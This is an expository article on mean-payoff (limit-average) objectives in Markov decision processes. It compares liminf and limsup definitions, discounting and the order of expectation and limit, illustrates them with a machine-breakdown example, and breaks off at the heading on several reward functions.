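# Limit-average (mean-payoff) objectives: the liminf definition, and requiring payoff 1 versus payoff above a threshold

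## Decision processes that never end, and how they are scored

A limit-average objective, or mean-payoff objective, scores an endless run of decisions by the average reward it earns per step in the long run. The idea comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a controller that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Operations researchers use these models to schedule repairs, stock warehouses and control queues. Computer scientists use them to verify systems with random behaviour and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. Many of these processes, such as the running of a telephone network, have no natural last step. They therefore have no final total to compare, and the controller's designer has to choose another way to turn an infinite list of rewards into one number.

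### A machine that breaks down

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, a reward for each action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. Shifting and rescaling can bring any bounded rewards into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which behaviour has the best average, so a reward of 1 can stand for the best possible step.

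A small example has two states, "up" and "down", and three actions:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | run | 1 | up with probability 0.9, down with probability 0.1 |
| up | slow | 0.8 | up |
| down | repair | 0 | up |

Running at full speed earns more per step, but every so often a step must be spent on repair. Problems of this kind are old, and Kallenberg's survey chapter *Finite State and Action MDPs* lists maintenance and repair among the standard applications. In these problems, someone observes the condition of a system and decides whether to leave it alone, service it or replace a part.

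A play is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the process can produce, such as up, run, up, run, down, repair, up, slow, and so on. The machine's controller sees the current state before choosing each action. In a partially observable process (a POMDP), it would receive only a signal, such as engine noise.

### Policies and the probabilities they create

A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from everything observed so far. The simplest policies, called positional, use no randomness and depend only on the current state. The machine has exactly two positional policies, "always run" and "always slow", since repair is the only option when it is down. A finite-memory policy can also use a memory with finitely many states. "Alternate between run and slow whenever the machine is up" needs two memory states, one for each action that could come next. Some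 policies need infinite memory. For example, "after the k-th breakdown, go slow for k steps" requires a counter with no upper limit.

Terminology varies between authors, which causes confusion. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, warn that there is no general agreement on whether a "stationary" policy may randomize. Other authors write "strategy" or "controller" instead of "policy".

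Once the policy and starting state are fixed, every finite beginning of a play has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always run" from up, the machine survives its first step and breaks on its second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) calls the set of all plays that share a given beginning a "cone". The probabilities of the cones uniquely determine the probability of every set of plays built up from them, including the set of all plays whose long-run average is at least 0.9.

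The machine could run forever without breaking, and that play would average 1. But the chance of surviving n steps is 0.9 to the power n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the play has probability 0. Because of such exceptions, theorems in this area often say "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, instead of "on every play".

### How a finite-memory policy settles down

A finite-memory policy turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain, which is a random process with no choices left. Each state of the chain pairs a state of the MDP with a state of the memory. The alternating policy has four such pairs, and the process can reach three of them: up with run next, up with slow next, and down with slow next.

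A recurrent class of a finite chain is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and whose states it then visits infinitely often. Every finite chain has at least one such class, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) notes in its review of the theory. The remaining states are transient, meaning that the chain visits each of them only finitely often, so it almost surely ends up in a recurrent class. If there are several classes, chance may determine which one the chain enters, and two plays under the same policy can then have different averages.

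Inside a recurrent class, each state has a fixed long-run frequency, which is the fraction of steps the chain spends there, and this fraction is the same on almost every play. It exists even if the chain keeps cycling. For example, if running the machine always broke it, the probability of being up at a given step would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but the machine would still be up for half the steps.

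The frequencies follow from a balance condition, since the chain must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For "always run", write x for the frequency of up and y for the frequency of down. The machine enters down only through a breakdown, which happens on a tenth of the steps spent up, and the two frequencies must add to 1:

y = 0.1x and x + y = 1, so x = 10/11 and y = 1/11.

The average reward is therefore 10/11 × 1 + 1/11 × 0 = 10/11, or about 0.909. Averaging over a whole cycle gives the same result. The machine runs for ten steps on average, including the one on which it breaks, then spends one step in repair, so it earns ten units of reward in eleven steps.

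"Always slow" averages 0.8. The alternating policy spends 10/21 of its steps running, 10/21 going slow and 1/21 in repair, for an average of 18/21, about 0.857. Always running is the better positional policy here, though this depends on the numbers. It averages 1/(1 + p), where p is the breakdown probability, so the two positional policies tie at p = 0.25.

Infinite memory spoils part of this picture. The chain may now have infinitely many states, frequencies need not settle, and the running averages (the total reward of the first n steps divided by n) may not converge at all. What survives is a weaker kind of settling, and it needs one more definition. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a controller can stay forever, moving between any two of the states. Formally it has two properties:

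- no action in the set has any chance of leading outside it;
- the actions in the set connect every state in it to every other.

The state "up" with the action "slow" is an end component of the machine. "Up" with only "run" is not, because running leaves "up" with probability 0.1. Adding "down" and "repair" to "up" and "run" gives a second end component, and the whole machine, with all its actions, is a third. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) equivalently describes an end component as a set of states that some memoryless policy turns into a recurrent class.

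An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Under any policy, with finite or infinite memory, the play almost surely ends up inside one maximal end component, as *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) notes. An analyst can therefore split a long-run problem into two questions, which are what maximal end components the controller can reach and with what probability, and how well it can do inside each. The machine is the easy case because its only maximal end component is the whole machine. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call such an MDP communicating. The best achievable average in a communicating MDP does not depend on the starting state, because the controller can always get back from a bad one.

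### Total, discounted and average reward

Take a play on which the machine happens to break at every second run, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. Three scoring rules are in common use:

| Scoring rule | Score of 1, 1, 0, repeated | Score of the same rewards after 100 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | infinite | infinite |
| Discounted reward, factor 0.9 | about 7.01 | less than 0.0002 |
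| Long-run average reward | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Total reward works well for tasks that end, such as reaching a target or deciding when to stop. In an endless process it usually diverges. "Always run" and "always slow" both have infinite total reward, so their totals can't be used to compare them.

Discounting fixes this by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so the sum is always finite. Sometimes γ represents something real. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of interest rates. γ can also be the probability that a process continues after each step. If some outside event may shut the process down after any step with probability 1 − γ, the expected discounted reward equals the expected total reward up to the shutdown. A factor of 0.9 would then describe a machine with an expected life of ten steps. If the task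 has neither an interest rate nor a chance of shutdown, someone has to choose γ arbitrarily, and the choice can change which policy is best.

The long-run average is the limit of the running averages. For the sequence above, the running averages begin 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/3 and converge to 2/3. When the running averages have no limit, the usual convention is to take their limit inferior, or liminf, which is the smallest value they keep returning arbitrarily close to. There is no discount factor, so a reward at the millionth step counts as much as a reward at the first.

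Averaging and discounting are closely related all the same. Let V be the expected discounted reward of "always run" from up. The first step earns 1. After it the machine is up with probability 0.9, and otherwise one repair step away from being up:

V = 1 + γ(0.9V + 0.1γV), which gives V = 1/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ)).

Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, equal to 1/(1 + 0.1γ). As γ approaches 1, this average approaches 1/1.1, which is again 10/11.

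### What the average ignores

The most important property of the long-run average, shown in the last column of the table, is that no finite beginning affects it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first k steps add at most k/n to the average of the first n steps, and for fixed k this goes to 0 as n grows. For example, a thousand wasted steps lower the average over a million steps by at most 0.001 and do not change the limit.

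This is often what the task calls for. Kazemi and colleagues contrast episodic tasks, such as running a maze or playing tic-tac-toe, with continuing ones, such as process control, where the interaction goes on indefinitely. In a continuing task the start-up phase is a tiny part of the whole, and the designer may not want the evaluation of a policy to depend on whether the machine was broken on the first day. A play that starts in down earns 0 once and then continues like a play that started in up, one step late, so its expected total reward stays about 0.909 behind. Such a lasting difference in total reward belongs to a policy's bias. The average criterion compares only gains, where a policy's gain from a state is its long-run average reward from that state.

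The rule suits a task badly if early rewards matter in themselves, or if the process will actually stop before the average settles. The policy "go slow for a million steps, then run forever" has a long-run average of exactly 10/11, the same as running from the start, although it gives up roughly 109,000 units of reward. An accident that halts production for a year and has no later effect would not change the average either. Kallenberg counts this as a disadvantage of the criterion, and *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) repeats an older complaint that the average is "insensitive and under selective".

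Early actions can still affect the average if their consequences last. If the first action broke the machine beyond repair, every later reward would be 0, and so would the average.

Blackwell optimality is a common refinement that keeps the long-run view but also takes early losses into account. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best discounted policy for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the best average, but *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) points out that a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell optimal. In the machine example, "always run" is Blackwell optimal, while the policy that idles for a million steps first is only average optimal.

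### Two traditions

Long-run averages entered the subject through Gillette's 1957 paper *Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities*, which dealt with games that never stop. As *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) presents Gillette's model, the payoff of an infinite play is the limit of its average rewards. Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* studied the expected average reward with a single decision maker and introduced policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step until no improvement remains. Feinberg and Shwartz date the systematic study of MDPs from that book. In 1962 Blackwell approached the undiscounted case by letting the discount factor tend to 1, and called it "substantially more difficult" than the discounted case in an abstract reprinted by the online archive Celebratio. Textbooks such as Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes*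 (1994) later consolidated this work. Researchers in verification, the field that proves that systems meet their specifications, built a second literature from logic and automata theory, which Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues cover at book length in *Games on Graphs* (2023). Their usual term is "mean payoff", and *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) treats "long-run average reward", "mean payoff" and "gain" as names for one quantity. Across the two literatures, "run" is also used for play, and "memoryless deterministic strategy" for positional policy.

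## Defining the payoff of a single play

The rewards along a play form an infinite list r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1. The limit-average payoff of the play is the liminf of its running averages:

payoff = lim inf aₙ as n → ∞, where aₙ = (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) uses this definition for partially observable processes, and *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) uses it for games. Chatterjee and Chmelík add up n + 1 rewards and divide by n, but this does not change the payoff, because the extra reward contributes at most 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

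Computing a liminf takes two steps. For each n, take the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of all the running averages from n onwards:

bₙ = inf {aₙ, aₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₂, …}.

As n grows, the set only loses averages, so bₙ never falls. Since bₙ also can't rise above 1, it has a limit. This limit is the liminf, so every play has a payoff whether or not its running averages converge. The limsup uses the supremum (the least upper bound) in place of the infimum. It is never below the liminf, and the running averages converge exactly when the two are equal.

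### A play with no long-run average

Alternate blocks of 1s and 0s whose lengths double each time: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The running averages at the ends of the blocks are:

| Block just finished | Steps so far | Ones so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two 0s | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| four 1s | 7 | 5 | 5/7, about 0.714 |
| eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 21/31, about 0.677 |
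| thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |

The j-th block of 0s ends after 4ʲ − 1 steps, (4ʲ − 1)/3 of them 1s, so the average there is 1/3. The block of 1s that follows ends after 2 × 4ʲ − 1 steps, (4ʲ⁺¹ − 1)/3 of them 1s, so the average there tends to 2/3 as j grows. Within each block the average only rises or only falls, so its liminf is 1/3 and its limsup is 2/3.

The averages keep swinging because each block is about as long as everything before it, long enough to pull the average back. If each block is q times as long as the last, the averages swing between 1/(q + 1) and q/(q + 1). Blocks of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on also grow without limit, but each block's share of the play so far shrinks to 0, and the averages converge to 1/2. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) uses blocks of lengths 1!, 2!, 3! and so on. The ratio of the newest block's length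 to the total length of all earlier blocks then grows without limit, so the liminf is 0 and the limsup is 1.

A controller can produce such plays in a very simple process. Bishop and colleagues describe one with a single state and two actions, with costs 1 and 0, where some policy generates any given sequence of 0s and 1s. In a milder example, the controller of the breakdown machine runs it for one step, goes slow for two, runs for four, goes slow for eight, and so on, repairing whenever necessary. The run phases average 10/11 and the slow phases 0.8, and on almost every play the running averages swing between about 0.836 and 0.873. The policy needs infinite memory, since under a finite-memory policy the averages would almost surely converge.

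### What a liminf guarantees

A payoff of at least v means that for every ε > 0 there is a time N such that the running average aₙ exceeds v − ε for every n ≥ N. A limsup of at least v is a weaker condition, because aₙ only has to exceed v − ε at infinitely many times for every ε > 0 and may drop far below v in between. Suppose someone requires the machine to average at least 0.85. Under the policy of doubling phases, the running average falls below 0.84 again and again, yet the policy meets the requirement if the payoff is the limsup, which is 0.873, and fails it if the payoff is the liminf, which is 0.836.

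The ε in the guarantee is necessary. For example, the rewards 0, 1, 1, 1, … have payoff 1, but their running averages, (n − 1)/n, are always below 1.

*Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) draws a similar contrast between what holds "eventually always" and what happens infinitely often, but applies it to the rewards themselves rather than to their running averages, which gives a different objective. In the doubling-block sequence, the liminf of the rewards is 0 because 0s never stop appearing, while the liminf of the running averages is 1/3.

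One could instead require an ordinary limit and count every play without one as a failure. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) notes that the limit-average is well defined only when the liminf and limsup coincide, and otherwise takes one or the other by convention. Requiring convergence would mean rejecting the doubling-block play even when the required average is only 0.3, although its running average never drops below 1/3. When the required payoff is exactly 1, the liminf definition already implies convergence, because no running average can exceed 1 and a liminf of 1 therefore means that the averages converge to 1. A limsup of 1 does not guarantee convergence, as the factorial blocks show.

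The guarantee sets no bound on N, which can differ from play to play. If blocks of 0s and 1s alternate with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the payoff is 1/2 although the stretches of 0s grow without limit. In *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) propose a stronger objective for cases such as a computer server that must not keep requests waiting arbitrarily long. It applies the threshold to the average over a window of bounded length that slides along the play. The play with growing blocks fails this objective for a threshold of 1/2, because a window of any fixed length eventually fits inside a stretch of 0s.

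### Costs, and the case for limsup

For costs, limsup is the cautious choice. If the limsup of the average cost is at most c, then for every ε > 0 the running average cost eventually stays below c + ε, whereas a liminf of at most c guarantees only that it falls below c + ε infinitely often. Bishop and colleagues accordingly use limsup as their main definition of average cost per unit time, though they note that both definitions are in use.

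The two conventions are mirror images:

lim inf (−xₙ) = −lim sup xₙ.

Negating the weights turns a liminf into a limsup, because the greatest lower bound of a set of negated numbers is minus the least upper bound of the original numbers. If cost is 1 minus reward, the doubling-block play has a liminf reward of 1/3 and a limsup cost of 2/3, which express the same fact. Switching from rewards to costs but keeping liminf would give a cost of 1/3, the most favorable value to which the average keeps returning. In *Quantitative games with interval objectives* (2014), where the payoff has to fall in given intervals, negating the weights and the interval endpoints turns the limsup version into the liminf version, so only the liminf version needs its own treatment.

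Limsup is also useful for rewards, and it is the right choice for showing that a target v is out of reach. If the limsup is below v, the running average eventually stays below v, whereas if only the liminf is below v, the average may still return to v infinitely often. Proving that no policy achieves a limsup of v is therefore stronger than proving that none achieves a liminf of v. Limsup also suits tasks where doing well at infinitely many moments is enough, for example if the controller may choose when to submit its running average for assessment.

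General principles of fairness over time do not favour either the liminf or the limsup. In *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, Nakamura (2025) studies the question in welfare economics, where the terms of the sequence are the well-being of successive generations. Two of the axioms are that reordering finitely many generations makes no difference, and that raising every generation's well-being by at least some fixed positive amount is an improvement. Together with continuity, a limited form of additivity and a consistency condition, these require evaluating a sequence by its long-run average whenever that average exists. When it does not, several rules satisfy all the axioms, including the liminf and the limsup of the running averages. People prefer the liminf because they want a reward guarantee that holds from some time on. Whether the choice changes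 any decision depends on the setting and on where the definition takes an expectation.

### Properties that later arguments use

Putting any finite history in front of a play leaves its long-run average unchanged, a property Brice calls prefix-independence. Discounted reward has only a weaker property, which Brice calls prefix-linearity. Putting the same history in front of two continuations changes their payoffs but never which one is better.

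It follows that no finite prefix fixes the payoff. If the machine is up after its first million steps, the payoff is 0.8 if it goes slow forever after, 1/2 if it breaks at every run from then on (the rewards then alternate between 1 and 0), and 1 if it runs forever without breaking. The last two continuations have probability 0, but they are plays of the process, and their payoffs are the lowest and highest that any play can have, so the first million steps have not narrowed the range at all. With discounted reward, a factor of 0.9 and a score normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the first 50 steps fix the score to within 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005.

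The order of rewards can matter even when the payoff is prefix-independent. Rearranging finitely many rewards doesn't affect the long-run average, but rearranging infinitely many can. For example, the doubling-block sequence and the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … are rearrangements of each other, since both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, yet only the alternating sequence has a long-run average.

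If every reward r becomes cr + d with c > 0, the payoff v becomes cv + d. (A negative c would swap liminf and limsup.) Chatterjee and colleagues use this to move any threshold a/b to 0 by replacing each weight w with bw − a. For a threshold of 9/10 on the machine, the rewards for run, slow and repair become 1, −1 and −9. "Always run" then averages 10 × 10/11 − 9 = 1/11, which is above 0, so its original payoff is above 9/10.

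Sums are less tidy. For two bounded sequences,

lim inf (xₙ + yₙ) ≥ lim inf xₙ + lim inf yₙ,

because over any tail the sum is never below the lowest x plus the lowest y. Guarantees therefore add up: if one source of reward averages at least 0.3 in the long run and another at least 0.4, their total averages at least 0.7. The inequality can be strict. Add the doubling-block sequence to its complement, which has a 0 wherever the original has a 1 and vice versa. Each has a payoff of 1/3, but their sum is 1 at every step and has a payoff of 1. The two sides are equal if at least one of the sequences converges. For limsup the inequality points the other way, so adding two limsups may overstate what the combined reward ever achieves.

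Exactly additive definitions of the payoff do exist. Nakamura shows that strengthening the additivity axiom leaves only linear rules whose value always lies between the liminf and the limsup of the running averages. These rules belong to a family called Banach limits. Depending on the rule, the doubling-block sequence could have any value from 1/3 to 2/3. The existence proof relies on the axiom of choice, and Nakamura warns that it may be impossible to construct any of these rules explicitly. They are therefore a poor basis for a requirement that someone has to compute or check, whereas the liminf has an explicit formula and lacks only exact additivity.

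### Discount factors close to 1

For "always run", the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ approached the long-run average as the discount factor γ approached 1. The same normalised score for a single play is

D(γ) = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

Its behaviour as γ tends to 1 always lies within the swing of the running averages:

lim inf aₙ ≤ lim inf D(γ) ≤ lim sup D(γ) ≤ lim sup aₙ.

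Bishop and colleagues state this chain for any sequence bounded above or below. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) cites Lippman (1969) and Sznajder and Filar (1992) for it.

The proof rests on rewriting D(γ) in terms of the running averages. Replacing each reward by the difference of two running totals and collecting terms gives

D(γ) = (1 − γ)²(a₁ + 2γa₂ + 3γ²a₃ + …).

The weights (1 − γ)²nγⁿ⁻¹ add up to 1, so D(γ) is a weighted average of the running averages aₙ. Let v be the liminf of the aₙ. For any ε > 0, there is an N such that aₙ exceeds v − ε for all n ≥ N. As γ approaches 1, the total weight on the first N − 1 running averages shrinks to 0, so the liminf of D(γ) is at least v − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this proves the left-hand inequality. The middle one holds by definition, and the right-hand one follows by applying the left-hand one to the negated rewards.

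Because of this averaging, D(γ) often swings much less than the running averages do. For the doubling-block sequence,

D(γ) = 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …,

which equals f(γ)/γ for the series f(x) = x − x² + x⁴ − x⁸ + …. *Solution to puzzle 141* gives a short proof that f(x) has no limit as x approaches 1. Since f(x) = x − f(x²), a limit L would have to satisfy L = 1 − L, so L would be 1/2. But f(4095/4096) is already slightly above 1/2. Since f(x) = x − x² + f(x⁴), f(x) is also greater than f(x⁴) for x between 0 and 1. Taking fourth roots of 4095/4096 over and over brings x towards 1 while f keeps rising from a value above 1/2, so f can't converge to 1/2. Keating and Reade (2000), in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*, prove the same result with the Poisson summation formula and note that Hardy had essentially obtained it in 1907. The oscillation is tiny, between about 0.497 and 0.503.

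The table sets this sequence beside a periodic one and two examples from Bishop and colleagues:

| Sequence of rewards | lim inf aₙ | lim inf D(γ) | lim sup D(γ) | lim sup aₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 repeated | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| doubling blocks | 1/3 | about 0.497 | about 0.503 | 2/3 |
| 0 from step k! up to step 2k! − 1 for each k, otherwise 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| factorial blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

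The liminf of the running averages is the strictest of the four measures, so a play that meets a threshold under it also meets that threshold under the other three.

If the running averages converge, the chain implies that D(γ) converges to the same limit, a result that Nakamura traces to Frobenius in 1880. Hardy and Littlewood proved the converse for rewards that are bounded on at least one side. Without such a bound, the converse can fail. For the rewards 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, D(γ) tends to 1/4, while the running averages alternate between 0 and values that tend to 1/2.

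All of this concerns one fixed sequence of rewards. It may not hold for optimal values, because the best play may change with the horizon or the discount factor. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) constructs a control problem in which the optimal average over a growing horizon and the optimal discounted reward tend to different limits. Bishop and colleagues cite a 1980 result of Feinberg that, with finitely many states, the best achievable values under all four measures are equal.

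## Placing the expectation, and checking whether liminf matters

A policy can usually produce many different plays, and their payoffs may differ. Scoring the policy as a whole takes an expectation over plays and a limit over time, and authors apply them in different orders:

- The expected liminf, E[lim inf aₙ], gives each play its own payoff and then averages over plays.
- The liminf of the expected averages, lim inf E[aₙ], averages over plays at each time n and then takes the liminf of the resulting sequence of numbers.

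Researchers in verification mostly use the expected liminf, because they start from a payoff for each play. MDP textbooks and reinforcement learning papers mostly use the liminf of the expected averages, which requires only the expected reward at each step. Both have limsup versions, E[lim sup aₙ] and lim sup E[aₙ].

### The order of the four scores

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy satisfies

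E[lim inf aₙ] ≤ lim inf E[aₙ] ≤ lim sup E[aₙ] ≤ E[lim sup aₙ].

The left-hand inequality is Fatou's lemma, and its proof is short. On each play, let bₙ again be the infimum of aₙ, aₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₂ and so on. For every m ≥ n we have bₙ ≤ aₘ, hence E[bₙ] ≤ E[aₘ], and therefore

E[bₙ] ≤ inf {E[aₙ], E[aₙ₊₁], E[aₙ₊₂], …}.

As n tends to infinity, bₙ increases to lim inf aₙ on every play. Since the bₙ are non-negative, the left side tends to E[lim inf aₙ] by the monotone convergence theorem. The right side tends to lim inf E[aₙ] by definition.

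The middle inequality holds for any sequence of numbers, and the right-hand one follows by applying Fatou's lemma to 1 − aₙ.

The bound on rewards is necessary. Suppose chance picks a number K, equal to k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the reward is −K × 2ᴷ at step K, K × 2ᴷ at the next step, and 0 at every other step. On each play the running average aₙ is −2ᴷ after K steps and 0 at all other times, so the expected liminf is 0. But E[aₙ] = 2⁻ⁿ × (−2ⁿ) = −1 for every n, so the liminf of the expected averages is −1 and the inequality fails. This can't happen in a finite MDP, because it has only finitely many different rewards.

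### Policies with a gap

Suppose a single fair coin toss decides whether the play is the doubling-block sequence of 1s and 0s or its complement. In both cases the running averages aₙ swing between 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected liminf is 1/3 and the expected limsup is 2/3. But exactly one of the two sequences gives reward 1 at each step, so the expected reward is always 1/2, and E[aₙ] is 1/2 for every n even though aₙ swings on every play.

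In a milder version of the breakdown machine example, the coin decides whether the doubling phases start with running or with going slow. The average in each play still swings between about 0.836 and 0.873, while the expected average settles at about 0.855. This policy therefore meets a required average of 0.85 under lim inf E[aₙ] but fails it under E[lim inf aₙ]. Which verdict is right depends on who bears the swings. The owner of a thousand such machines, each with its own coin, would see a combined average close to 0.855 in the long run, while the owner of a single machine would see its average keep swinging.

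The order of the expectation and the limit also matters for objectives built on individual rewards. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) describes a process with two equally likely plays, whose rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The limsup of the rewards is 1 on both plays, but the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. The running averages converge to 1/2 on both plays, so the order makes no difference for them.

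For running averages, the gap can be almost as wide as the whole range of rewards. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) gives an example in which the controller chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. It divides time into blocks that start at steps 1, 3, 15, 255, 65,535 and so on, each roughly the square of the one before. At the start of each block, it chooses 0 for the whole block with some small probability, and 1 otherwise.

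If the small probability is 0.01, the expected reward is 0.99 at every step. But the random choices are independent, so almost surely infinitely many blocks consist of 0s, and each of these blocks is so much longer than everything before it that it pulls the running average close to 0. For example, if the block starting at step 255 consists of 0s, the running average at its end is below 0.004. The payoff of almost every play is therefore 0.

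A small change makes the example more extreme. Let the n-th block consist of 0s with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks. These probabilities shrink to 0, so E[aₙ] tends to 1, the best possible value. But their sum is infinite, so almost surely infinitely many blocks consist of 0s. This policy is therefore optimal if the score is lim inf E[aₙ] and as bad as possible if the score is E[lim inf aₙ].

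| Policy | E[lim inf aₙ] | lim inf E[aₙ] | lim sup E[aₙ] | E[lim sup aₙ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin picks the doubling blocks or their complement | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| coin picks the first phase of the machine | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.873 |
| each block is all 0s with probability 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| the n-th block is all 0s with probability 1/n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four policies use infinite memory. Under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP, the running averages converge almost surely, and the four scores are equal.

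### Why the gap closes at the optimum

In a finite MDP whose state the controller sees, the best achievable value is the same under all four scores, even if policies can use infinite memory. Gimbert proves in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* that every finite MDP has a positional policy that maximizes the expected limsup, which is the largest of the four scores for any policy. Call this policy σ and its expected limsup v. The running averages under σ converge almost surely, so all four scores of σ equal v. Any other policy has an expected limsup of at most v, so by the chain of inequalities its other three scores are also at most v. Therefore v is the best value under all four scores, and σ achieves it.

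Gimbert's theorem covers any payoff that is prefix-independent and "submixing". A payoff is submixing if cutting two sequences into finite pieces and interleaving the pieces never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two sequences. The limsup of the running averages is submixing because, at any time, the running average of the interleaved sequence is a weighted average of the running averages of its two parts, so it can't exceed both.

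The liminf of the running averages does not have the property. If we interleave the doubling-block sequence with its complement, taking one reward from each in turn, each pair of rewards adds up to 1. The new sequence therefore has payoff 1/2, although each part has payoff 1/3. This is why the argument proves the result for limsup first and then uses the chain to extend it to liminf.

For the machine, this means that no schedule of running and going slow has an expected limsup above 10/11. Oscillation can make a policy's four scores differ, but it can't raise the best value.

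The result also justifies the common shortcut of searching for the best policy only among positional ones. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats it as well known that the search can be limited this way. For positional policies, the choice between the four definitions doesn't matter. It could matter, as in the last row of the table, when scoring a policy supplied by someone else that uses an unbounded counter or keeps changing its behaviour forever.

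### When the controller sees only signals

In a POMDP the controller may need to remember its past signals, so the argument through positional policies is no longer available. Venel and Ziliotto prove a replacement. Let vₙ be the best expected average over the first n steps. For a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and signals, they show that vₙ converges to a limit v∞, and that for every ε > 0 some policy without randomness satisfies

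E[lim inf aₙ] ≥ v∞ − ε.

They call this property a pathwise uniform value. Under every policy, E[aₙ] is at most vₙ, so lim inf E[aₙ] and lim sup E[aₙ] are at most v∞. The best achievable value is therefore v∞ for both scores and for the expected liminf.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille had already proved a weaker property, the uniform value, under which one policy comes within ε of the best expected average at every sufficiently long horizon. Their policies randomized, and they left open whether that was necessary and how the running averages behave on individual plays. The policy with blocks of 0s shows that the uniform value doesn't settle the second question, since the policy is nearly optimal at every long horizon but its running average keeps falling far below the optimum on almost every play. A policy with a high expected liminf can't behave this way. By Fatou's lemma, it also has a high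 expected average at every sufficiently long horizon, so the pathwise property implies the uniform one.

Venel and Ziliotto first prove the result for gambling houses, a more general model in which the controller directly picks a probability distribution for the next state, and then adapt the proof to POMDPs. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best policies for longer and longer horizons and record how often each visits each state. A limit of these frequencies is a distribution over states that some policy can maintain forever.
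2. If the process starts from that distribution, an ergodic theorem shows that the running averages under this policy almost surely converge, and the limit is the best value available from the starting state.
3. From the real starting point, steer the process close to such a state and then imitate the policy from there, losing at most ε.

The ε can't always be removed. Suppose a controller may test a hidden setting as often as it likes before committing forever to one of two actions. Each test earns 0 and may give the wrong result. After committing, only the action that matches the setting earns 1 per step. More tests make a mistake less likely and don't lower the long-run average, so the best value is 1. But the controller must stop testing to earn anything, and some chance of a mistake remains when it does.

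The expected limsup can differ from the other three scores in a POMDP. Suppose a fair coin permanently sets a hidden switch to left or right. At each step the controller guesses the setting and earns 1 if the guess is right, but it never receives any signal. Every guess is right with probability 1/2, so v∞ is 1/2. If the controller guesses left and right in alternating blocks of lengths 1!, 2!, 3! and so on, the limsup of the running averages is 1 for either setting, so the expected limsup is also 1.

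### A checklist

For one reward function and finitely many visible states, anyone looking for the best policy can use whichever definition is easiest to work with. The definition needs checking in these cases:

| Setting | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| scoring a given policy with infinite memory | all four scores may differ, apart from their order |
| a controller that sees only signals | the best expected limsup may be too optimistic |
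| several reward functions | limsup may allow combinations that liminf rules out |
| the larger or smaller of several averages | infinite memory may beat every finite-memory policy |
| uncertain transition probabilities | an optimal policy may not exist |
| an opponent who moves at the same time | good policies may need infinite memory |
| infinitely many states | averages may fail to converge even if there is nothing to choose |

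### Several reward functions

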